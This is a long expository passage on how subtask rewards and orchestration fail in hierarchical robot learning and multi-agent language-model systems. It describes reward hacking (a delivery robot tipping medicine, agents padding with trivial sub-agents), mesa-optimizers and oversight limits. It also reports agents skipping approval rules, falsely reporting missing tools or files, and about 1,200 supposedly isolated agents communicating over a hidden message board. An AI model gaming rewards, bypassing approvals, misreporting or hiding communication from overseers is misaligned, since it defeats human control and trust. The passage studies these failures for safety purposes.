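Experiments confirm that a plan can do harm when it influences actions. Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA correct instructions but changed the object names in its reasoning, and success on the Goal tasks fell by about a fifth. Alpamayo 1.5 failed in a similar way without any tampering. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the model got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that reasoning with text about accelerating, the model finished the route every time.

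When a wrong plan controls the robot, a person or a runtime monitor can at least read the plan before the robot moves and stop the robot in time. SEAL has no such check, because its verifier compares each outcome only with the current step. A designer could also give the verifier the original request and have it reject bad steps before sampling begins. Under the simple model above, enforcing the remaining steps would raise success only if those steps were right more often than the low level is on its own.

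## How can the reward for a subtask work against the whole task?

A delivery can go badly even if the plan is sound and the hospital robot follows every step. One cause is that engineers, like Dayan and Hinton's managers, usually train each skill with a reward for its own subtask, and that reward doesn't reflect how the skill affects the rest of the delivery.

### The quickest crossing and the quickest delivery

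Dietterich (2000) distinguished two kinds of optimality in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. A hierarchical policy is recursively optimal if every sub-policy is the best one for its own subtask, given how the sub-policies below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same hierarchy gets more reward on the whole task.

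The reward for a subtask can conflict with the whole task over a choice as small as which door a robot uses. Suppose the patient's room lies beyond the ward, and the subtask "cross the ward" ends when the robot leaves through either of two doors.

| Door | Crossing | Rest of the trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Far | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

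A sub-policy that gets more reward for a shorter crossing takes the near door, and the delivery takes four minutes longer than necessary. No single part is at fault, since the crossing and the trip from the near door are both as quick as possible. The report "crossed in 3 minutes" is also true. The same could happen with danger instead of time, for instance if the near door opened onto a crowded waiting room.

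MAXQ, Dietterich's method, splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward collected while subtask a runs, and C is the reward that the parent task i collects afterwards. For the near door, V is −3 and C is −10. The parent can learn both values, but it has only one command for crossing the ward, so it can't specify the other door. The sub-policy could choose the other door, but it trains only on V.

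Dietterich accepted this weakness deliberately, because a sub-policy that doesn't depend on what comes next can be learned once and reused anywhere. It can also use a simpler description of the state, which for "cross the ward" can leave out the robot's destination.

The usual fix is a pseudo-reward, an extra training reward that depends on where the subtask ends. With −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one, the skill learns to take the far door. Only the difference of six minutes matters, but it has to be about right. From a spot one minute from the near door and nine from the far one, the near door is better (11 minutes in total against 13), and the skill chooses it when the difference is six. If the engineer set the difference at ten, the robot would cross the ward to the far door and take two minutes longer overall.

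Setting these values correctly requires knowing how the rest of the task will go. Dietterich describes one automatic method that solves the whole hierarchy repeatedly with better and better guesses, and another that solves a series of large optimisation problems. The first isn't always faster than solving the problem without a hierarchy, and the second takes a lot of computation. In his experiments, he gave every acceptable exit a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other exit a fixed penalty, such as −100. This worked well on his test problems, but the programmer still has to decide which exits are acceptable.

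A badly chosen subtask reward can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Dietterich imagines a robot that loses L points on a square beside one door, and a programmer who sets a penalty of 10L for using the other door. The recursively optimal robot then crosses that square every time, and its loss grows with L.

Designers can also give the skill more information about the task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a MAXQ programmer can add relevant features, such as the destination, as inputs to a subtask. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, by Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, the parent task adds a subsidy to its child's reward, so that maximizing the child's reward also serves the whole task. In the ward, a subsidy worth six minutes for the far door would be enough. Both remedies tie the skill more closely to one plan, which makes it less reusable.

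### Passing the test without doing the subtask

A subtask reward needs a test of whether the subtask is complete, and training teaches the sub-policy to pass that test. Dietterich found in his experiments that such tests are easy to get wrong. In one example, a robot must go from the left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand one. The programmer counts the second subtask as complete if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which seems natural because the first subtask also ends when the robot leaves a room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door. The first sub-policy then returns it to the right-hand room, and the two sub-policies alternate forever, with every call counted as a success.

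The hospital robot's "hand over" skill could have a similar fault. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 when a sensor detects that the tray is empty, with a discount of 0.99 per step. Finding the nurse takes 60 steps and works 90% of the time, so the expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.49. Tipping the medicine onto the floor takes five steps and always empties the tray, so its expected reward is about 0.95. Ordinary training would favour tipping. Unlike a robot that goes to the desk because the nurse always sat there, this one has the wrong reward from the start, so more varied training wouldn't help.

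This is reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define by comparing a proxy reward with the true one. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The crossing reward is also hackable by this definition, because switching from the far door to the near one saves two minutes in the ward but adds four to the delivery.

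Skalse and colleagues show that a designer usually can't avoid the problem by narrowing the subtask reward so that it omits parts of the true reward but never contradicts it. If every policy is available, including randomised ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result concerns what is possible and doesn't establish how likely training is to find the harmful policy. A skill with few available actions may also be unable to do much damage.

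Reward hacking happens in practice. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of accident risks, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) mention an evolutionary program that had to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also warn that reward hacking can often go undetected inside a larger system, and a sub-policy always operates inside one.

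### When the high level games the subtask reward

The high level can exploit subtask rewards as well. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can hand subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. Each copy earns a reward for its own task, and its parent can earn a bonus when the copy succeeds. The bonus encourages a model that rarely delegates to try delegating.

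They compared two versions of the bonus in a crafting game, where an agent makes an item from ingredients that it may first have to make. One version paid 0.4 for each successful child, and the other paid 0.4 times the share of children that succeeded. The payoffs follow from the formulas:

| What the agent does | Bonus per success | Bonus for success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
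| Solves it with two successful children | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Fails it, with ten trivial children that succeed | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Given the bonus for each success, the agent learned to launch many children on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of children and the training time grew out of control, and success on the actual task collapsed after step 40 of a 50-step run. The successes on those subtasks were real, so checking each child's work would have revealed nothing wrong.

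The bonus for the success rate kept training stable, but it leaves some incentive to add easy children. An agent that could solve the task alone still gains 0.4 by adding one trivial child, and an agent with one difficult child that succeeds half the time can raise its average rate by adding easy ones. The bonus can't exceed 0.4, so failing the task never earns more reward than solving it. Gandhi and colleagues drop the bonus when the model already delegates enough.

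Removing subtask rewards as well would hurt performance. In a separate comparison on the crafting game, agents reached 89% success when each copy was rewarded for its own subtask and 79% when every copy was rewarded for the top-level result. The game is a favourable case because it can check each subtask exactly. For long documents and web research, Gandhi and colleagues had another language model judge the children's work. The recursive agents still beat single agents, with 40% success against 24% on 50 web-research questions, so the judge was evidently useful. But a child could still learn to write answers that the judge overrates, and a final score wouldn't show how often that happened.

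A larger system has a similar reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that runs many sub-agents at the same time. According to the developer, Kimi, it trains on

reward = λ₁ · (sub-agents started) + λ₂ · (share that finish) + (result of the whole task)

where the words in brackets stand for scores. The first term addresses "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything through one agent although it could use many. Paying for sub-agents invites the padding that Gandhi and colleagues observed, so training gradually shifts the emphasis to the result. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), adds that a measure called critical steps helps to separate real parallel progress from padding. Gandhi and colleagues note that training updates only the orchestrator and keeps the workers fixed. Fixed workers can't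 learn to exploit their own rewards, though they also can't learn to do their subtasks better.

### Hierarchy as a form of oversight

The same structure that allows these failures might also help people supervise an agent. Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as one way to handle tasks where careful human judgement takes too long to give for every training example. The top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions, so it may be able to learn from rare human rewards. It gives the agents below it synthetic rewards for completing their subtasks, and they can learn from those as often as they need to. A person could rate one delivery, and the synthetic rewards would cover the thousands of motor commands involved.

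Amodei and colleagues write only that a successful approach to hierarchical learning "might naturally facilitate scalable oversight". In a footnote, they add that sub-agents may "take actions that don't serve top-level agent's real goals", and compare this with a person's worry that the top-level agent doesn't serve the person's goals. A sub-agent that tips the medicine onto the floor is doing what its synthetic reward favours, not disobeying, and the top-level agent is in the position of a designer who wrote a poor reward.

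If that analogy holds, hierarchy moves part of the oversight problem down a level, where someone still has to make sure the synthetic rewards are right. This may be much easier for "the medicine is in the nurse's hand" than for "the patient received good care", which is the best argument for the proposal. The argument is weaker when the high-level policy writes its own subtasks, because nobody has examined the tests for those subtasks in advance.

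A more speculative worry is that training a sub-policy could produce a network that itself searches through options and picks those that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a network a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Its objective may match the reward during training but differ from it elsewhere. For example, if every door in training is red, a network that gets reward for reaching doors might search for ways to reach red things.

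Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is not a subsystem or a subagent, so a skill doesn't become one by sitting at the lower level of a hierarchy. It would have to search internally for ways to meet an objective. The synthetic reward of such a skill might differ from what the designer wanted, and its internal objective might also differ from the synthetic reward. Correcting the tray sensor would address only the first fault. Goal misgeneralisation is broader because it doesn't require internal search.

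Whether hierarchy makes this more or less likely is also conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which training can either tune a network's responses to N different situations or build in a general ability to search:

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total effort available in training, x is the amount of search the network does when it runs, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build in that much search. Suppose each unit of search takes ten units of training effort. With four situations, spending those ten units on tuning instead would give each situation 2.5 units, which is better than one unit of search. With 100 situations, each would get only 0.1, so search is better.

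This suggests that narrow skills are less likely to become mesa-optimizers than one general agent, and Hubinger and colleagues propose restricting the tasks of individual systems. The argument might apply to a skill that only grasps vials, but it gives little reassurance about Gandhi and colleagues' agents, which use one general model at every level. Hubinger and colleagues chose theoretical considerations over concrete examples, and they wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also noted that, without a precise definition of optimisation, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer.

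### Judging a long task in short pieces

Yan and Lipton (2024) prove in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain assumptions, hierarchy can extend limited human supervision. In their model, an episode has Hₕ subtasks of Hₗ steps each, and a person can give reliable feedback only on stretches of up to max(Hₕ, Hₗ) steps. With three subtasks of 100 steps each, a person can judge one crossing of the ward or the list of three high-level choices, but not all 300 steps of the delivery. Their own example is a long essay, where a reader rates the outline and the individual arguments separately.

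The high level chooses an action a in state s, and a given goal function g turns that choice into a goal state g(s, a). The sub-policy then earns, at each step h,

r(s′, a′) + κ · 1[h = Hₗ and s′ = g(s, a)]

Here r is the person's score for the step, between 0 and 1. The second part is a bonus κ for being in the goal state at the last step. Its size is

κ = max(2HₕHₗ, C)

In the delivery, all 300 steps together can earn at most 300 points, so the bonus for a single subtask is at least 600. The constant C covers cases where 600 is too small. If a shortcut earned 10 extra points at a 1% risk of missing the goal, κ would have to exceed 1,000 to make the shortcut a net loss. C has to be large enough to rule out every such shortcut.

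Yan and Lipton measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over training compared with the best policy that reaches its goals. Their main theorem shows that, with high probability, the regret of the whole hierarchy is at most the sum of the subtasks' regrets plus a term for random variation. If imperfect sub-policies lose two points in each of three subtasks, the delivery loses about six.

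The bonus for reaching a subtask's goal makes it possible to add up losses this simply. A robot that ends "cross the ward" in the wrong place can ruin everything after it, and the reward for the crossing alone wouldn't reflect that damage. But a sub-policy that misses its goal loses a bonus larger than the whole episode is worth, which is the most damage the miss can do. The subtask's own regret therefore covers the harm to later subtasks. When skills reach their goals reliably, each one also starts where the plan expects, so the high-level policy doesn't have to keep adjusting to changes in their results.

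With a standard learning method for each subtask, the average loss per episode over K episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so cutting it tenfold takes about 100 times as many episodes. The person scores only short, low-level stretches. But the theorems concern expected reward, so they don't rule out rare accidents.

### Why comparisons may need a second level

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. Yan and Lipton show that comparisons within subtasks may then be insufficient, however many a person makes. In their model, the chance of preferring attempt τ₁ to τ₂ depends only on the difference between their values:

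Pr(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(u(τ₁) − u(τ₂))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Imagine that a nurse compares pairs of trips to the near door, and separately compares pairs of trips to the far door. Adding 50 points to the value of every trip to the far door wouldn't change any of her answers. The comparisons can identify the best trip to each door, but they can't tell the high level which door to use.

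The remedy is to have people compare sequences of high-level choices too. They have to make an assumption about how well the sub-policies carry out those choices, and Yan and Lipton analyse two such assumptions. The table gives their bounds on the final loss, where Nₗ and Nₕ are the numbers of low-level and high-level comparisons.

| Feedback | Bound on the loss shrinks as | Low-level comparisons needed to cut their term tenfold |
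|---|---|---|
| High level, judged with the current sub-policies | Nₗ^(−1/2) + Nₕ^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| High level, judged as if subgoals were carried out perfectly | Nₗ^(−1/4) + Nₕ^(−1/2) | 10,000 times as many |
| Low level only, where that is enough | Nₗ^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

The last row applies when comparisons within subtasks cover everything that matters for the high-level choice. For example, if a trip's value depends only on its length and smoothness, and the nurse has compared trips that vary in both, the robot can use what it learned to compare the doors. Yan and Lipton advise against high-level feedback in such cases because it only slows learning.

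Judging a plan as if its steps will go perfectly takes less work, but it ignores the sub-policies' failures. A nurse might approve a route through a narrow corridor without knowing that the robot tends to clip beds there. This error shrinks as the sub-policies improve. To judge the plan with the current sub-policies, she would have to keep track of how well each one performs. If she relies on the same reports as the high-level policy, neither will detect a failure that the reports omit. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance could supply the information, but leave the method to future work.

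### When goals are unreachable or badly chosen

The theorems assume that every subgoal the high level can set has a policy that reaches it with probability 1. Yan and Lipton defend this assumption by pointing to tasks that people already know how to divide, such as essays with outlines. A physical robot will rarely meet this standard exactly, because a visitor may block the ward for longer than the time limit. When the high level generates its own subgoals, some may be impossible to reach.

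When success is uncertain, the large bonus can encourage recklessness. Suppose a cautious crossing reaches the bed in time on 80% of runs, and one that pushes past visitors does so on 95%. With κ = 600, the extra 15 percentage points add 90 points to the pushy crossing's expected reward. The step scores for a whole crossing total at most 100, so a person would have to score the pushy crossing more than 90 points below the cautious one to make the robot prefer the cautious one.

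The high level has some protection against impossible subgoals. When Yan and Lipton's algorithm estimates a subtask's value, it subtracts κ times the share of past attempts that missed the subgoal. If a subgoal fails every time, its estimated value eventually drops by at least 600 points, which is more than the whole delivery can earn, so the high level stops choosing it if it has an alternative. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) uses a similar penalty in a practical learning method. On a fraction of attempts, the lower levels follow their current policies without experimenting, and the high level loses reward if they miss the subgoal. With both methods, the robot has to fail at a subgoal before the high level learns to avoid it.

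The bonus also assumes a perfect test of whether the robot has reached its goal. In the theory, the test compares the final state with the goal state. In a hospital, the test would be a sensor or a trained classifier, and a sub-policy that found a mistake in it could earn 600 points, compared with at most 100 for good conduct on the way. The large bonus makes the losses add up neatly, but it also increases the reward for passing the test without reaching the goal. A person watching the short stretch might notice medicine on the floor if the camera shows it.

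The learned policy can still be poor when the goals are reachable and the test is perfect because, as Yan and Lipton acknowledge, it is "only as good as the goal function". If the goal function turns "cross the ward" into "be at the near door", the bonus makes the robot arrive there reliably, but the delivery still takes 13 minutes. The regret is zero by the theorem's measure. If the high-level policy can set either door as a goal, it can learn to choose the far one and save four minutes.

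Yan and Lipton partly relax this assumption by giving the learner several goal functions and letting it learn which one leads to the best return. This works if someone has included a good goal function. They leave open how a system could learn good goal functions from limited human supervision.

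## How do groups of language-model agents fail under an orchestrator?

Suppose a hospital asks a language-model orchestrator to restock the medicine cupboards on wards A and B. The orchestrator may spend at most £20,000 in total, and a pharmacist has to approve the order. It splits the job between two agents, one per ward, and writes a brief for each. The agents do the work and report back, and the orchestrator merges their reports into one order. The job can go wrong at any of these five stages and still produce an order that looks normal.

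### Two catalogues of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, grouped into three classes.

| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%), stepping outside the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
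| Checking and stopping | 24% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These percentages are each type's share of the failures, not the share of runs that fail. They also don't isolate the effect of working in a team, because a lone agent can ignore its instructions too. The models date from around the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frequencies are mostly of historical interest.

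The list is probably incomplete as well. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from developers' reports on GitHub. It found that 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in the earlier catalogue. This matching of types is rough, since a direct reading of 50 cases agreed with it on only 36, but that reading put the share without a counterpart even higher, at 78%. The earlier catalogue makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

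In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Their agents act for different people or organisations, and each has private files the others cannot open, so the study is not a replication. But in some scenarios everyone has the same goal and a lead agent coordinates a few specialists, which is close to an orchestrator with workers.

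### Splitting the job

Suppose a hospital has a spending limit of £20,000, and the orchestrator tells each ward's agent to spend no more than that. Agent A places an order for £14,000 and agent B places one for £13,000. Both agents followed their instructions and reported their spending truthfully, but their combined orders put the hospital £7,000 over its limit.

Neither agent could have noticed. If ward B had needed nothing this month, a sensible orchestrator might have given agent A exactly the same brief. In symbols, let b(x) be the brief that agent A receives under split x. If

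b(bad split) = b(good split)

then agent A has no evidence about which split it is working under, and a more capable model in its place would have none either. A forgotten subtask is the extreme case. If the orchestrator never asks anyone to check for recalled medicines, every brief it does write can still be flawless.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about orchestrators in general. An orchestrator's workers usually cannot see the full task, so if it divides the task badly, everything they produce is affected. A worker can notice some bad divisions, such as when it is assigned something impossible. It could notice more if its brief included the original request and the other agents' briefs, but that would give up the simplicity that Dayan and Hinton gained by hiding the larger task from workers.

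The share of failures caused by bad task decomposition varies a lot between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) attributes 34% of failures to it in one coding system and none in two other systems. The samples look small, since the coding system's figures would fit a total of 29 failures, 10 of them from bad decomposition.

An orchestrator can also split a task completely and correctly but pointlessly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes a Minecraft task in which a single agent looks up a recipe, lays out the materials and crafts the item. A team with an orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the third could have done everything. Across the whole benchmark, adding an orchestrator cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%.

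When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on a web-research benchmark, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator in all three model families.

### Writing the brief

Now suppose the orchestrator gives each agent a limit of £10,000 but leaves out the requirement for the pharmacist's approval. Agent A has a login for the supplier's website, so it places the order and reports "ward A restocked, £9,400". The report satisfies the brief but doesn't show that the order went out without the pharmacist's approval.

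Shekkizhar and colleagues found that delegated subtasks frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the original constraints, including price ceilings and approval requirements. Some agents then took unauthorised actions. An orchestrator's brief summarises the task, so it can lose information just as an agent's report back can.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme that divides hand-off failures into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. In the hospital, a brief might omit the number of beds (a data gap), say "the usual supplier" when the wards use different suppliers (referential drift), contain a garbled dose (signal corruption), or go to an agent that has no login (a capability gap).

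A worker could prevent some of these failures by asking a question. In Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of failures, and withholding information for only 0.8%. But an agent tends to ask only when the brief seems unclear, and leaving out the approval rule doesn't make it seem unclear.

The wording of the original request also affects whether lead agents delegate at all. In the legal scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, lead agents tended to contact a specialist if the task named the document the specialist held. When the task didn't name the document, lead agents with a full directory of colleagues often contacted nobody and drafted without it. A developer who tests a system with helpfully worded tasks could therefore overestimate how well it delegates.

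### Doing the work

The agents' plans can also conflict. Suppose the central pharmacy has 40 spare boxes of an antibiotic, and two agents each plan to take 30 of them instead of ordering more. Each plan is reasonable alone, but together they leave the wards 20 boxes short.

Duplicated work is more common than this kind of conflict, but harder to measure. Kim and colleagues report redundancy scores between 0.41 and 0.50 for their teams, and teams under an orchestrator had the lowest score. They describe redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so the exact scores are hard to interpret. Some duplication is useful, because comparing two answers to the same question can expose an error.

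Letting workers message each other directly doesn't necessarily help them coordinate. Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% when all communication went through the orchestrator and 12.4% when workers could also message each other.

Workers may also communicate without the orchestrator or the engineers knowing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident during a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They built the board inside a shared store of software packages, where any agent with permission to install a package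 could leave a message.

Hidden communication between workers is a problem for any system that counts their agreement as evidence. If agents A and B independently report that a medicine costs £12, their agreement is good evidence for that price. But if B copied the price from A over a channel hidden from the orchestrator, B's report adds no evidence.

### Reporting back

A worker's report can be false without intent to deceive. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, an agent claimed that it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched the pages with a short script. Other agents may accept such a claim and stop trying. Some agents that handled customer records marked items as pending on the grounds that a tool had not issued them, although they had not yet called the tool.

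The finished documents also contained false reports of missing material. Lead agents wrote that files were "not provided" when another agent had them and no agent had asked for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outside observer can't tell this mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent had access to. For the hospital, "the supplier's price list was unavailable" could mean that the list doesn't exist, that the agent didn't look, or that it looked in the wrong place.

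Teams can also fail when agents report problems honestly. Some lead agents kept asking for an item after a colleague had told them it was unavailable. In teams that grew over time, the questions continued endlessly and the team never submitted anything. That failure is visible, whereas a report of "ward A restocked" from an agent that couldn't find two of the thirty medicines hides the shortage.

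### Merging the results

The orchestrator may merge the results too early. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely filed their final document before their teammates had replied, more often in larger teams. The agents' software had no reliable way to tell a slow reply from a deadlock.

The orchestrator may also merge an error into the result. Reid and colleagues imagine a company where a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and orders materials for 105,000 units, paying extra for fast delivery. Each later agent plans around the wrong number. Every step after the first is competent, so a check of only those steps would find nothing wrong.

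A person would probably have looked at the chart again. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although some repeated another agent's calculations. But this finding only covers what agents do without being told to, and a designer can make the check a required step. For example, the hospital's orchestrator could open the stock record itself before it approves any order above a certain size.

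Work that passes through several agents has not necessarily been checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

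Newer models still have trouble with verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to more recent models and compared how often checks passed incorrect work in failed and successful runs.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |

Faulty checks are clearly associated with failure, but part of that link is built in, because a checker can't wrongly approve an error in a run that has none. The 43% also means that many Kimi K2 runs succeeded despite a faulty check, so an engineer who looked only at final scores would miss a large share of the faulty checks.

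### How errors grow across a team

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of error growth. Suppose n workers each make an error with probability p, independently of each other, and one uncorrected error ruins the job. If nobody checks the work,

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p

With four workers and p = 5%, the job fails 18.5% of the time, which is 3.7 times the failure rate of one worker. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, p(1 − d) replaces p in the formula. Catching 80% of the errors would reduce the job's failure rate to 3.9%.

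The comparison makes teams look worse than they are. A single agent doing all four subtasks, with the same 5% chance of an error in each, would also fail 18.5% of the time. In this model, adding subtasks raises the risk of failure, but dividing them between agents does not. The model also overestimates the orchestrator's ability to catch errors if the orchestrator runs on the same language model as the workers. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, so the orchestrator may overlook the errors its workers are likely to make.

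Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google, measured error growth in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave every structure about the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per trial. Independent workers couldn't communicate, and the system joined their answers without comparing them.

| Structure | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
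|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Workers under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Workers who debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The relative failure rates follow from the average success rates. The paper itself puts this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The 17.2 is a trace-level factor, which estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that a team without an orchestrator fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but the theorem limits the ratio of failure rates to n, the number of agents, and the main teams had at most four, so neither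 figure can be such a ratio.

The factor also did not significantly predict success after Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The rates of particular kinds of error are better evidence for an orchestrator. Independent workers left out relevant context at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator, and contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8%, compared with 9.1%. So an orchestrator seems to catch errors, but on average this only brought the team back to the level of one agent working alone.

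### Finding the agent responsible

After a failure, an engineer needs to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with that action corrected) = 0

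where τ is the original run and the later actions adjust to the correction. In the story of the misread chart, this rule blames the forecasting agent. The purchasing agent could also have saved the run by questioning the number, but its mistake came later and so doesn't count. Statistics based on this rule will therefore tend to understate failures at the merge.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm that assembles a team for each question produced 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

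The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, which is usually the case once a system is in use.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
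|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

For the generated teams, every method was worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline results are averages from two different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. Combining the two methods found the right step in Magentic-One's logs 12.3% of the time, at almost nine times the cost of reading the log once. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

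These methods had more information than most orchestrators do, because they could read everything the agents wrote. An orchestrator that keeps only its workers' final messages couldn't use these methods. However, the results come from models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, were not consistently better than GPT-4o, but current models may well be.

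Inaccurate attributions can still be useful to an engineer if there are enough of them. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. An engineer can use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but it doesn't help someone explain why a particular order went to the supplier without approval.

### One agent or several

A single agent keeps the whole job in one memory and writes no briefs, so it can't leave the £20,000 limit out of one. When several agents divide the work, they have to compress what they know into messages and spend part of their budget on reading and writing them. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Whether dividing the work is still worthwhile depends heavily on the task.

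| Task | One agent | Workers under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could study regulation, read company filings and assess operations without waiting for each other, whereas in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small difference in fixing software is weak evidence of a real effect.

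Teams also tended to bring no benefit when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the most capable models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, although one of the main reasons to use a team is to put more computation into a problem.

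Developers who build these systems often accept much higher token use. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic of a fifteenfold increase. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents outperformed single agents in web research, which is compatible with the controlled comparison, since a team should do well on questions that divide into separate searches.

These success rates don't show how a team got its results. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an overall score credits the agent that finishes the task but does not measure failures of coordination, checking and conduct along the way. A restocking team that filled both cupboards without the pharmacist's approval would get full marks if the test only counted medicines. For that job, it would make sense for several agents to look up prices and stock levels in parallel, and for one agent with the full request, including the spending limit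 and the approval rule, to place the order.

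## Does a reusable skill do what its description says?

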